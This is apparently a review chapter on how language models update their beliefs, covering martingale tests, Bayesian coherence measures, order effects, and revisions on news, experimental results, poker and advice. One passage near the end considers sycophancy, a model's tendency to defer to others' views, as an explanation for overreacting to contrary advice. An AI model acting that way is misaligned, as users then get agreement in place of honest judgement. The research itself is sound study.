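Memory loss is a standard counterexample to the reflection principle. Someone who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner is nearly certain of it, but knows that in a year they will have forgotten the meal. Their credence will then be perhaps 0.1, roughly the fraction of their dinners that are spaghetti. The principle tells them to lower their credence to 0.1 now, which is absurd. In other counterexamples the reasoner expects to become irrational, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen (1995) answered such criticism with a more general version of the principle. Spohn (2023),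 in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original to be about learning and other favourable changes, which excludes forgetting. This exception matters for AI agents that delete old text to save space. An agent that expects to lose its log file should not adopt now the credence it will have after the loss.

Some philosophers doubt that rules for revision apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that a model's beliefs can change through further training, but argues that it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. The experiments below avoid this question by treating text in the prompt as the evidence, which is enough to find out how a model's answers will change when another document is added to the prompt.

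### Tests on text the model writes itself

In mathematics, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A Bayesian reasoner's credences form a martingale. For the coin with an unknown bias, the exact credence in heads after three heads in four flips is 0.67. If the reasoner imagines one more flip, it should imagine heads two times in three, which would raise the credence to 0.71, and tails one time in three, which would lower it to 0.57. The weighted average is still 0.67, because imagining a flip provides no new evidence.

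Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by showing models a series of coin flips, having them write many continuations, and checking whether the average prediction drifted. Their motivating example is a company that has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the other 50. If the average prediction moves, the model has created knowledge out of nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

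After 50 real flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common on continuations of 100 flips, but Falck and colleagues recognize that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because small lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip will lapse at least once in 63% of 100-flip continuations. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, however, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted even on short continuations, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted on made-up patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 to GPT-4, all without a reasoning mode, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

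Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and read the token probabilities at each step. A model's earlier answers are no evidence about the right one, so its average probabilities should not change. Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

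Kim and colleagues tried two ways to remove the early drift. The first was to add to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had given to the plain question in separate runs. The second was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its own later ones. Each reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The table shows how Llama's accuracy and calibration error (ECE) changed on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

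| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, one answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| After training, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the probabilities settled on much worse answers than the model gave to the plain question. Seeds restored the accuracy and reduced the drift but made calibration worse on this test. Training with five seeds, however, lowered the ECE below the plain question's on all three question sets. Still, Kim and colleagues warn that a lack of drift guarantees only internal consistency. A model given its last ten answers will be stable if it repeats them in the same proportions, whether or not they are right.

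### Predictable changes during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable revisions in models' written reasoning. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a claim at each stage. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in credence = M × prior credence + constant

If credences form a martingale, the slope M should be zero. A positive slope means that credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model moves further towards whatever it already favoured. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.05 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.3.

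When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, system prompt and subject. The six models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasting questions, 0.09 for decisions on whether to accept research papers and 0.10 for opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

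Random error in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because a rating that is too high by accident will tend to be followed by a fall, which pushes the slope below zero. But a change in tone could explain them. If a model has effectively settled on an answer before it starts writing, but opens with cautious phrases and ends with firm ones, the ratings will move away from the middle although its credence hasn't changed. The slope also can't show whether the opening credence is too moderate or the final one too extreme. For forecasts, there is some evidence that the final one is too extreme. Larger violations were associated with worse Brier scores, and at a slope of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, but this is a correlation across different models and prompts.

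Models given new data can make the opposite mistake and overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked reasoning models' credences as they chose experiments and saw the results. Besides the slope, it used the excess-movement statistic, which compares how much credences move with how much uncertainty they remove. In the usual version, movement is the squared change in credence, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. For the outage assistant reading the logs, both come to 0.067. A reasoner whose movement exceeds the reduction on average is overreacting. The models' credences moved most after the first results, which seemed to replace most of what they had believed beforehand. Later revisions were better proportioned.

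Tests on real questions measure both a model's consistency and the accuracy of its expectations. The martingale rule concerns the future that the reasoner expects. If that expectation is wrong, the reasoner's credences can drift predictably even though every revision follows from its own assumptions. Falck and Kim avoid this problem because the model generates the future in their tests.

### Agreement with the model's own likelihoods

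An assistant that keeps its probability at 0.30 whatever the logs contain passes the averaging test perfectly. A researcher can detect this failure to update by comparing the assistant's posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods, as Filbry and colleagues did in the animal game.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this agreement with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence x, they calculate

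expected shift = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

observed shift = log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

For an exact Bayesian the two are equal. The BCC is the correlation between them over many cases.

In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured the probability the model gave each author's name before and after the remark, and the probability it gave the remark after each name. GPT-4o wrote the material for ten such categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons. The researchers tested models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, that had received only the initial training on text.

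The BCC rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But the BCC is a correlation and ignores scale, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of observed against expected shifts shows how far the models moved, and it was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the models for which Imran and colleagues list it. At a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of about 2, so the outage assistant would go from 0.30 to 0.46 instead of 0.63.

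Some of this apparent under-updating may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and random error in the expected shifts flattens the slope. But even if all the scatter came from such error, the corrected slope for the largest Qwen model would be only 0.87. Imran and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Sobotka and colleagues applied the BCC to their strategic games. In early rounds, the beliefs they read from a model's activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs it stated. Agreement with the rule declined as the games went on, but part of the decline could be an artefact, because later rounds require smaller revisions and the same amount of noise therefore lowers the correlation more.

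Asking a model for its estimates can also affect the result. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that models reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, in a scenario about whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse. GPT-4o revised in the right direction but tended to stop short of the implied figure. The order of the questions also substantially affected the reported posteriors. Imran and colleagues prevented this by obtaining the prior, likelihood and posterior in separate runs.

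Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use a measure that does register the size of each error, the information processing gap. It builds on a result that the economist Arnold Zellner published in 1988. Zellner counted the prior and the likelihood as the information that goes into an update, and the posterior and the overall probability of the evidence as the information that comes out. Bayes' rule is the only update for which the two amounts are equal. For any other update the difference is

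gap = Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / bᵢ)

where qᵢ is the posterior the model gives to hypothesis i and bᵢ is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. This is a KL divergence, with the model's posterior now in the first position. If the outage assistant accepts the prior of 0.30 and the ratio of 4, its gap is 0 at 0.63, 0.23 if it stays at 0.30, and 0.29 if it jumps to 0.95.

The gap does not measure distance from the truth. If the release is at fault, 0.95 is the better forecast even though it has the larger gap. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the same point about Zellner's measure in general, and adds that a different rule would be best under a different measure of information.

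According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen and colleagues asked models for a prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses and multiplied them to get the reference posterior. They then tried several ways of having a model take in the evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task than the exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' likelihoods describe the world poorly. Making such a model consistent by having a program multiply its stated likelihoods can therefore make its answers worse.

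In the outage example, the assistant's revisions can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose the log error is a routine warning that appears in half of all outages, whatever the cause, but the assistant keeps its old likelihoods. Its revisions to 0.63 and 0.10 still follow exactly from those likelihoods. But the warning is not evidence about the cause, so the correct credence stays at 0.30, and the assistant adds 3 units of expected loss each time it sees the error and rolls back the release. Only outside records would reveal the mistake. The assistant's likelihoods imply that the error appears in 38% of outages, but it actually appears in 50%, so over many outages the assistant's average credence after reading the logs will be 0.36 instead of 0.30.

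### The order of the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, and the order doesn't change the product. If two signs are independent given the cause, the assistant must reach the same credence whichever it sees first.

Suppose the assistant finds the log error, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, and sees no climb in memory use, which has a ratio of one third. The correct credence is 0.36 whichever it checks first. An assistant that gives older evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its ratio, ends at 0.22 if it reads the logs first and at 0.50 if it checks memory first. A researcher can detect this fault by changing the order of the evidence and comparing the final credences, without knowing the right answer or any of the likelihoods. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this approach with research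 findings.

Statisticians call observations exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, as with the patients in Falck's drug trial. If a model's predictions for such patients depend on which patient it fills in first, the company has conflicting forecasts and no reason to prefer any of them. Exchangeable predictions must have the martingale property, so if a model fails Falck's test, its predictions must depend on the order.

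The order of evidence sometimes carries information. It matters whether memory use climbed before or after the release, and an engineer who reports one finding first may be signalling that it is the most important. A fair test must shuffle only items whose order carries no such information, or state the times explicitly so that shuffling doesn't remove them.

### Keeping a secret choice fixed

A model may also have to keep something unchanged throughout a conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which item the model had chosen, so the question never entered the main game. Nothing in the game gives the model a reason to change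 its choice, so its answer should always be the same. The table shows how often the answer changed from one turn to the next.

| | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% |

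Nearly every game contained at least one change. Reasoning had no consistent effect on this, although it made DeepSeek-V3.1 contradict itself less often in its visible answers. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to exclude random variation, but couldn't do so for some reasoning models, including Claude, so those models' figures may be partly due to chance.

The models may never have made a choice. When a model writes "I have chosen" without naming an item, the conversation contains no item for later turns to refer to, and the model may work out a plausible one each time someone asks. DeepSeek-V3.1's figures for named things fit this explanation. Its top answer changed in 38% of turns, but its probabilities for the ten items barely moved, with an average KL divergence of 0.09 between turns. Several items probably had nearly equal probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change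 which one ranked first.

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave at the first check. In the number game, the model's target then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but every game still contained contradictory answers. The model named the same item more consistently when asked, but the training did not make its answers in the game fit that item. Targets stayed fixed when the conversation included the model's choice.

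## Revising on news, research findings and other people's opinions

A headline, a laboratory result or a colleague's opinion comes without a likelihood ratio, so a model has to judge how far to move its credence. Researchers who test this judgement can seldom calculate the correct posterior, so they often use other standards, such as a human crowd's forecasts, the eventual truth or the model's own later credences. The choice of standard affects whether a revision looks too small or too large.

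### News and the human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' forecast revisions with those of Metaculus forecasters. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 human forecasts each. They treated every new comment on a question as a sign of fresh news, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

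Each model answered the question twice, in separate prompts. One prompt gave the date the question opened, and the other gave the article's date, title and headline. The model's revision is the difference between its two answers. The models were three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ordinary models they were based on.

Yuan and colleagues classified each change in confidence as up, down or unchanged. The models' stated confidence moved the same way as the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, while choosing among the three at random would match 33% of the time. The models' revisions typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 points, and the models were further from the crowd after the news than before it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are inconsistent and tend to revise too little.

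The evidence that the models revise too little is weaker than the evidence that they revise inconsistently. Squared error doesn't distinguish a revision that is 15 points too large from one that is 15 points too small, and the models often changed their forecasts when the crowd did not. The crowd's revision also reflects everything that happened since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. If the crowd rose from 0.40 to 0.70 over three months of reports, a model that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 on one of those reports may be right. Giving the models every collected headline up to that date did not help, and the two larger reasoning models did worse, though even that list leaves out most of what the forecasters had read.

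The two sides are also on different scales. Yuan and colleagues convert the crowd's probability P with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(P / 0.5)))

A crowd that is certain gets a confidence of 0.73, while a model that gives the highest rating on its scale gets 1. When a crowd rises from 0.55 to 0.70, the increase counts as only 0.08, so a model that matched the crowd exactly would still show an error.

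The models did better when Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. On this question, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Yuan and colleagues infer that the headlines contain usable evidence that the models fail to turn into numbers. That is plausible, but the larger models often answered "still" (no change), which could account for some of the gain.

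Yuan and colleagues prefer the crowd's forecast to the eventual outcome as a standard, because an outcome does not show what it was reasonable to believe at the time. If the evidence supports 60%, a forecast of 100% is overconfident even if the event happens. A proper scoring rule can detect this overconfidence over many questions, though not from a single one. On questions like this, forecasts of 100% have an expected Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 expected for forecasts of 60%. The better argument for the crowd is that 203 outcomes are a small, noisy sample, while the crowd provides a graded forecast for every date.

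The crowd is accurate but not perfect. Over five years, about half of the observed frequencies on Metaculus fell within the 90% interval around ideal calibration, compared with the roughly nine in ten expected from a perfectly calibrated crowd. Still, few forecasters beat a crowd. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This supports using the crowd to judge how high a credence should be, but gives less support for using it to judge how much one headline should change that credence, because a crowd can react late or for unrelated reasons.

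Newer systems forecast far better than EvolveCast's small models would suggest. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasting systems built on language models). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that the professionals had won every such comparison before its publication. But in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than 75% of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes from that benchmark's results that the best models probably now match people with exceptional forecasting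 records.

These results make it unlikely that the best systems handle news as badly as the small models did. But the results measure forecast accuracy, and a system can forecast well without revising its earlier forecasts by the right amount. It might make a new forecast from all the available news each time, or copy a market price if there is one.

### Research findings in decibans

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* judges models' estimates against actual experimental results. In its benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model estimates how likely it is that a particular experiment supports a hypothesis such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". The researchers withhold that experiment's result and show the model up to 16 related results, asking for a probability before showing any and again after adding each one. The data come from real studies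 of how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits.

The researchers measure each revision in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced for evidence that arrives piece by piece:

revision in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

For an exact reasoner, the shift in log odds from a piece of evidence, in decibans, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the outage example, the log error has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 6.0 decibans, and the memory climb has a ratio of 3, or 4.8 decibans. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the two together shift the log odds by 10.8 decibans, whatever the starting credence. A shift of one deciban raises a credence of 0.50 to 0.56.

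The unit separates the revision from the prior, which matters because the models' probabilities were generally too low. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements are significant, so a sceptical prior is sensible for real experiments. But the researchers built the test so that half of the hypotheses were supported. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, both at high reasoning effort, had Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. A simple recalibration, fitted on other cases with known outcomes, lowered the scores to 0.206 and 0.200. The models could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, and much of their error came from the overall level of their probabilities.

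The researchers checked the size of the revisions against the outcomes. If a model revises by 10 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times higher than after a negligible revision from a similar starting credence. The slope of actual against claimed decibans is 1 if revisions are the right size and below 1 if they are too large, and it was below 1 for every model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, had a slope of 0.13 without reasoning, so the outcomes justified only 1.3 decibans of a 10-deciban revision. The model treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 as if the ratio were 10.

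Some of this over-updating is an artefact of sampling. All the models except one gave a single randomly sampled answer at each step, and random variation between answers looks like revision unrelated to the truth, which lowers the slope. The exception, a deterministic version of Qwen3 trained as a classifier to output one number instead of text, still had a slope of 0.41. So over-updating is real in at least that model, but its size in the others is uncertain.

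A model that over-updates at each step may still change its credence little overall, because its revisions can cancel each other out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, less than any other model. Comparing only the first and last credences could therefore make an over-updating model seem to update too little.

### Order effects and conflicting pairs

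The researchers tested for order effects by placing one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order. Since the evidence is the same each time, the final probability should be too. The first-position effect in the table is the final probability when the strong result comes first minus the average when it comes later. A positive figure means the model gives more weight to early evidence.

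They also tested whether the weights of conflicting results can be added together. They reversed the direction of the effect in a supporting result to make its mirror image, then showed the model each one alone and both together. If the supporting result alone moves the model by +6 decibans and its mirror image by −5, the pair should move it by +1. The last column gives the average departure from that sum.

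| | Brier score | First-position effect (decibans) | Departure from the sum (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3 after reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 after reinforcement learning, reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 trained as a classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
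| GPT-5.6-sol, high effort | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The order effects are small, at most about one deciban, and GPT-5.6-sol's is indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning shifted the effect by about half a deciban towards later evidence, both before and after training.

Some models depart much further from the sum of the two weights. A departure of 7.54 decibans changes the odds by a factor of nearly 6, enough to move a credence from 0.50 to 0.85. Some departure may be legitimate, because adding the weights assumes that the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Two reports that match in every detail except the direction of the effect are suspicious, and a careful reader might discount both, but would be unlikely to end up as far from the sum as Qwen3 did without reasoning.

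Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, brought large gains. The reward for each answer was 1 minus its Brier score. Without reasoning, the trained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.89, and it was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The slope excludes the 68% of this model's cases in which the stated probability did not change.

The revisions improved even though the reward never scored them directly. Better forecasts don't guarantee better revisions, though. The classifier had the best Brier score in the study but also the largest order effect, and it departed further from the sum than any model except the untrained Qwen3 without reasoning. A developer who selects a model by its forecasting score could end up with one that handles a sequence of findings badly.

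### Experimental results and poker hands

Models also tend to over-update when they choose experiments and receive the results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) search for the best protein, reaction or material among hundreds to more than a hundred thousand combinations. In each of ten rounds, the model picked three to ten combinations and saw how well they worked. GPT-5-mini then read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination.

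The researchers applied the slope test that He and colleagues used, in which a negative slope indicates overreaction. Errors in GPT-5-mini's readings also push the slope below zero, so the researchers related each change to the reading from one round earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(change, previous reading) / Cov(current reading, previous reading)

An error in the previous reading does not affect the later change, so it no longer creates a false link between them. For a simulated Bayesian reasoner with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, close to the true value of zero. The correction works only if errors in different rounds are unrelated. If GPT-5-mini misread a model the same way every time, some bias would remain.

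After the correction, the models still overreacted on average, and their first revision was about three times as large as a typical later one. A second measure, based on which combinations the models chose, gave similar results, so emphatic language in the reasoning doesn't fully explain the overreaction.

The researchers also varied how much relevant knowledge the models could use. One prompt named the chemicals, another replaced the names with labels but kept properties such as size and charge, and a third disguised the task as a search over unrelated words such as types of car and tree. The models overreacted with all three prompts, so the overreaction does not depend on having relevant knowledge.

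In poker, researchers can calculate how strong the evidence is. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama 3.1 70B about an opponent's hand in a two-player game. They compared these with two exact calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also included how the opponent had played. A good player should revise their estimates a lot after a revealing bet and hardly at all after a routine one.

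Llama's revisions were three to six times too large, and their size barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). It gave worthless hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its credences were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions, which Ilanyan and Jain describe as inertia. That term is misleading, because the model revised its credences so much. The revisions did not bring it closer to the right answer because they reflected little of the opponent's play.

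### Advice and the model's own earlier answer

Advice from another person or model is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the adviser is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed them an answer attributed to a second model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final choice. The second model was fictitious, so the researchers could set both.

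Kumaran and colleagues also controlled whether the model could see its own first answer. A language model has no memory of an exchange beyond the text in its prompt, so they could record the model's first answer and its token probabilities, then have it choose again from a new prompt in which "xx" replaced that answer. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they remember their answers. In a comparison condition, the prompt left the first answer visible.

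The main tests used Gemma 3 12B. Across all types of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The difference was clearest when the adviser's answer was replaced by "xx", so that the prompt contained no new evidence. In these cases, the model never changed its answer and was overconfident by 21 points when its first answer was visible, but its final confidence was almost exactly right on average when that answer was hidden.

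In a second task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It corrected this answer 74.5% of the time but abandoned its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so the effect is not simple copying. It also isn't caused by text in the prompt outweighing facts learned in training, because it was about as strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

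The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. A Bayesian would do the opposite, giving some weight to another model's answer as a second opinion and none to its own earlier answer, which came from the same facts without any reasoning and so adds no information. One possible excuse is that in ordinary conversations an earlier answer may reflect work that is no longer visible, so trusting it can be a useful habit, though there was no such work here.

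When its first answer was hidden, Gemma revised too much after contrary advice. Its revisions were on average 2.58 times the correct size. Suppose a model gives its answer a credence of 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The likelihood ratio is 7/3 against the model's answer, so the odds fall from 4 to 1.7 and the credence should fall to 0.63. The model should keep its answer, but a revision 2.58 times as large would take the credence to 0.37 and make it switch. After supporting advice, Gemma's revisions were close to correct, at 1.1 times the correct size.

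An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence. But when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and to 0.96 for those with 70%.

In an ordinary conversation the model's answer stays visible, so both biases operate at once and partly cancel. When the model received contrary advice, it was overconfident in its first answer by only 9 points on average if that answer was visible, but underconfident by 30 points if it was hidden. A user who saw only the 9-point error might think the model had weighed the advice fairly well.

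Kumaran and colleagues also found both effects in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. They had no access to o1-preview's token probabilities, so they could confirm only its tendency to keep a visible answer. All of these models are old by late 2026.

### Why revisions are too small in some settings and too large in others

| Evidence | Models | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Small models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Human crowd's revision | Often in the wrong direction, reportedly too small |
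| Biological findings | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3 | Actual outcomes | Too large |
| Results of chosen experiments | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | Model's own later credences | Too large, mostly at the start |
| Opponent's play in poker | Llama 3.1 70B | Exact posterior | Three to six times too large |
| Contrary advice | Gemma 3 12B | Exact posterior | 2.58 times too large |
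| Supporting advice | Gemma 3 12B | Exact posterior | About right |
| Model's own visible answer | Gemma 3 12B | No change | Confidence rises by 21 points |

Part of the contrast comes from the different standards used to judge revisions. A model's revisions look too small when compared with those of a crowd that has read more than the model. When the standard is the outcome, random variation in the model's answers makes its revisions look too large. EvolveCast is the only study here that reports a general tendency to revise too little, and the humans in its comparison had access to the most evidence.

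Model size does not reliably predict whether a model updates too little or too much. In BayesBench's coin task, smaller models tended to under-update and larger ones to over-update, which would fit EvolveCast's results with small models. But when Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction of change, the smallest reasoning model overreacted and the larger ones were cautious.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a short piece of news cannot shift what a model learned in training. If so, models should under-update most on the subjects they know best. Two results contradict this. In the biochemical study, models that knew the chemicals also overreacted, and in the latitude task, a single sentence of advice easily outweighed what Gemma had learned about real cities.

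A better explanation for many of the results is that models do not distinguish well enough between strong and weak evidence. A model that revised by 5 decibans whatever it read would revise more than four times too much when the true likelihood ratio was 1.3 (1.1 decibans), and only a third as much as it should when the ratio was 29 (14.6 decibans). It would therefore over-update on weak evidence and under-update on strong evidence, as Edwards found in people. This pattern fits the poker results closely. It also fits the biological findings, most of which bear only indirectly on the hypothesis, and the protein example in which Gemma 4 31B without reasoning treated a ratio of 29 as 1.8.

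Older tests show the same problem with irrelevant text. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with passages taken from other questions. The passages should have left its confidence unchanged, but its average stated confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.86. But GPT-4o did state higher confidence when a claim came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, and Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate. So revisions usually grow with the strength of the evidence, but too slowly, and the fixed-size revisions in poker are an extreme case of this.

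The strength of the advice cannot explain why contrary advice had so much more effect than supporting advice from an equally accurate source. Kumaran and colleagues consider whether the cause is sycophancy, a tendency to defer to other people's views that training on human approval may encourage. They argue that a deferential model would also give too much weight to advice that agreed with it, which Gemma hardly did. They propose instead that the model is especially sensitive to contradiction, but this describes the pattern without explaining its cause. Comparing a model before and after training on human approval would help to distinguish between these two accounts.

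Whether a model can see its own earlier text explains another part of the pattern. Gemma held on to its answer only when that answer was visible. He et al. found that models became more entrenched as they reasoned step by step with their earlier reasoning visible, and the same effect may contribute when a model sticks with an early interpretation in a long task. It can't explain EvolveCast's results, because each model there answered the second prompt without seeing its first forecast.

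Hiding a model's earlier answer when asking it to reconsider stops it from favoring that answer, but it still overreacts to contradiction. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, this turned moderate overconfidence in the first answer into much larger underconfidence. Confidence was best calibrated when the model was asked again in a fresh prompt containing neither the first answer nor the objection. If the accuracy of the objection's source is known, the user can then treat the objection as separate evidence and combine it with the model's new confidence using Bayes' rule.

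## Choosing what to ask and when to stop asking

In most of the tests so far, the experimenter decided what evidence the model saw. An assistant at work usually has to choose its own evidence, and every log it reads or question it asks takes time. It needs a way to compare possible questions and a rule for when to stop asking and act.

### Information gain and value of information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

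H = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 / pᵢ)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a credence of 0.30 has an entropy of 0.881 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by each answer's probability. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, when it splits the possibilities in half, so 20 such questions can identify one item among about a million.

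Suppose the outage assistant has a credence of 0.30 that the release is at fault, which gives an entropy of 0.881 bits, and considers reading the logs. With probability 0.38 it will find the error, and its credence will rise to 0.63, with an entropy of 0.950 bits. With probability 0.62 it will find nothing, and its credence will fall to 0.10, with an entropy of 0.459 bits. The average entropy after reading the logs is 0.645 bits, so the expected gain is 0.236 bits. Finding the error would leave the assistant more uncertain than before, because its credence would be closer to one half, but the expected gain is positive as long as entropy falls on average.

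The value of information is the amount by which an answer should lower the expected loss from the decision that follows. When the probability that the release is at fault is 0.30, the better action is to leave it in place, with an expected loss of 1.20. If the assistant reads the logs and finds the error, it will roll back the release, with an expected loss of 2.21. If it doesn't find the error, it will leave the release in place, with an expected loss of 0.39. The average of these two losses, weighted by the probability of each result, is 1.08, so reading the logs lowers the expected loss by 0.12.

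| Check | Credence before | Expected information gain | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 0.30 | 0.24 bits | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| Memory use, before the logs | 0.30 | 0.16 bits | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Memory use, after finding the log error | 0.63 | 0.18 bits | 2.21 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Memory use, after finding no log error | 0.10 | 0.07 bits | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |

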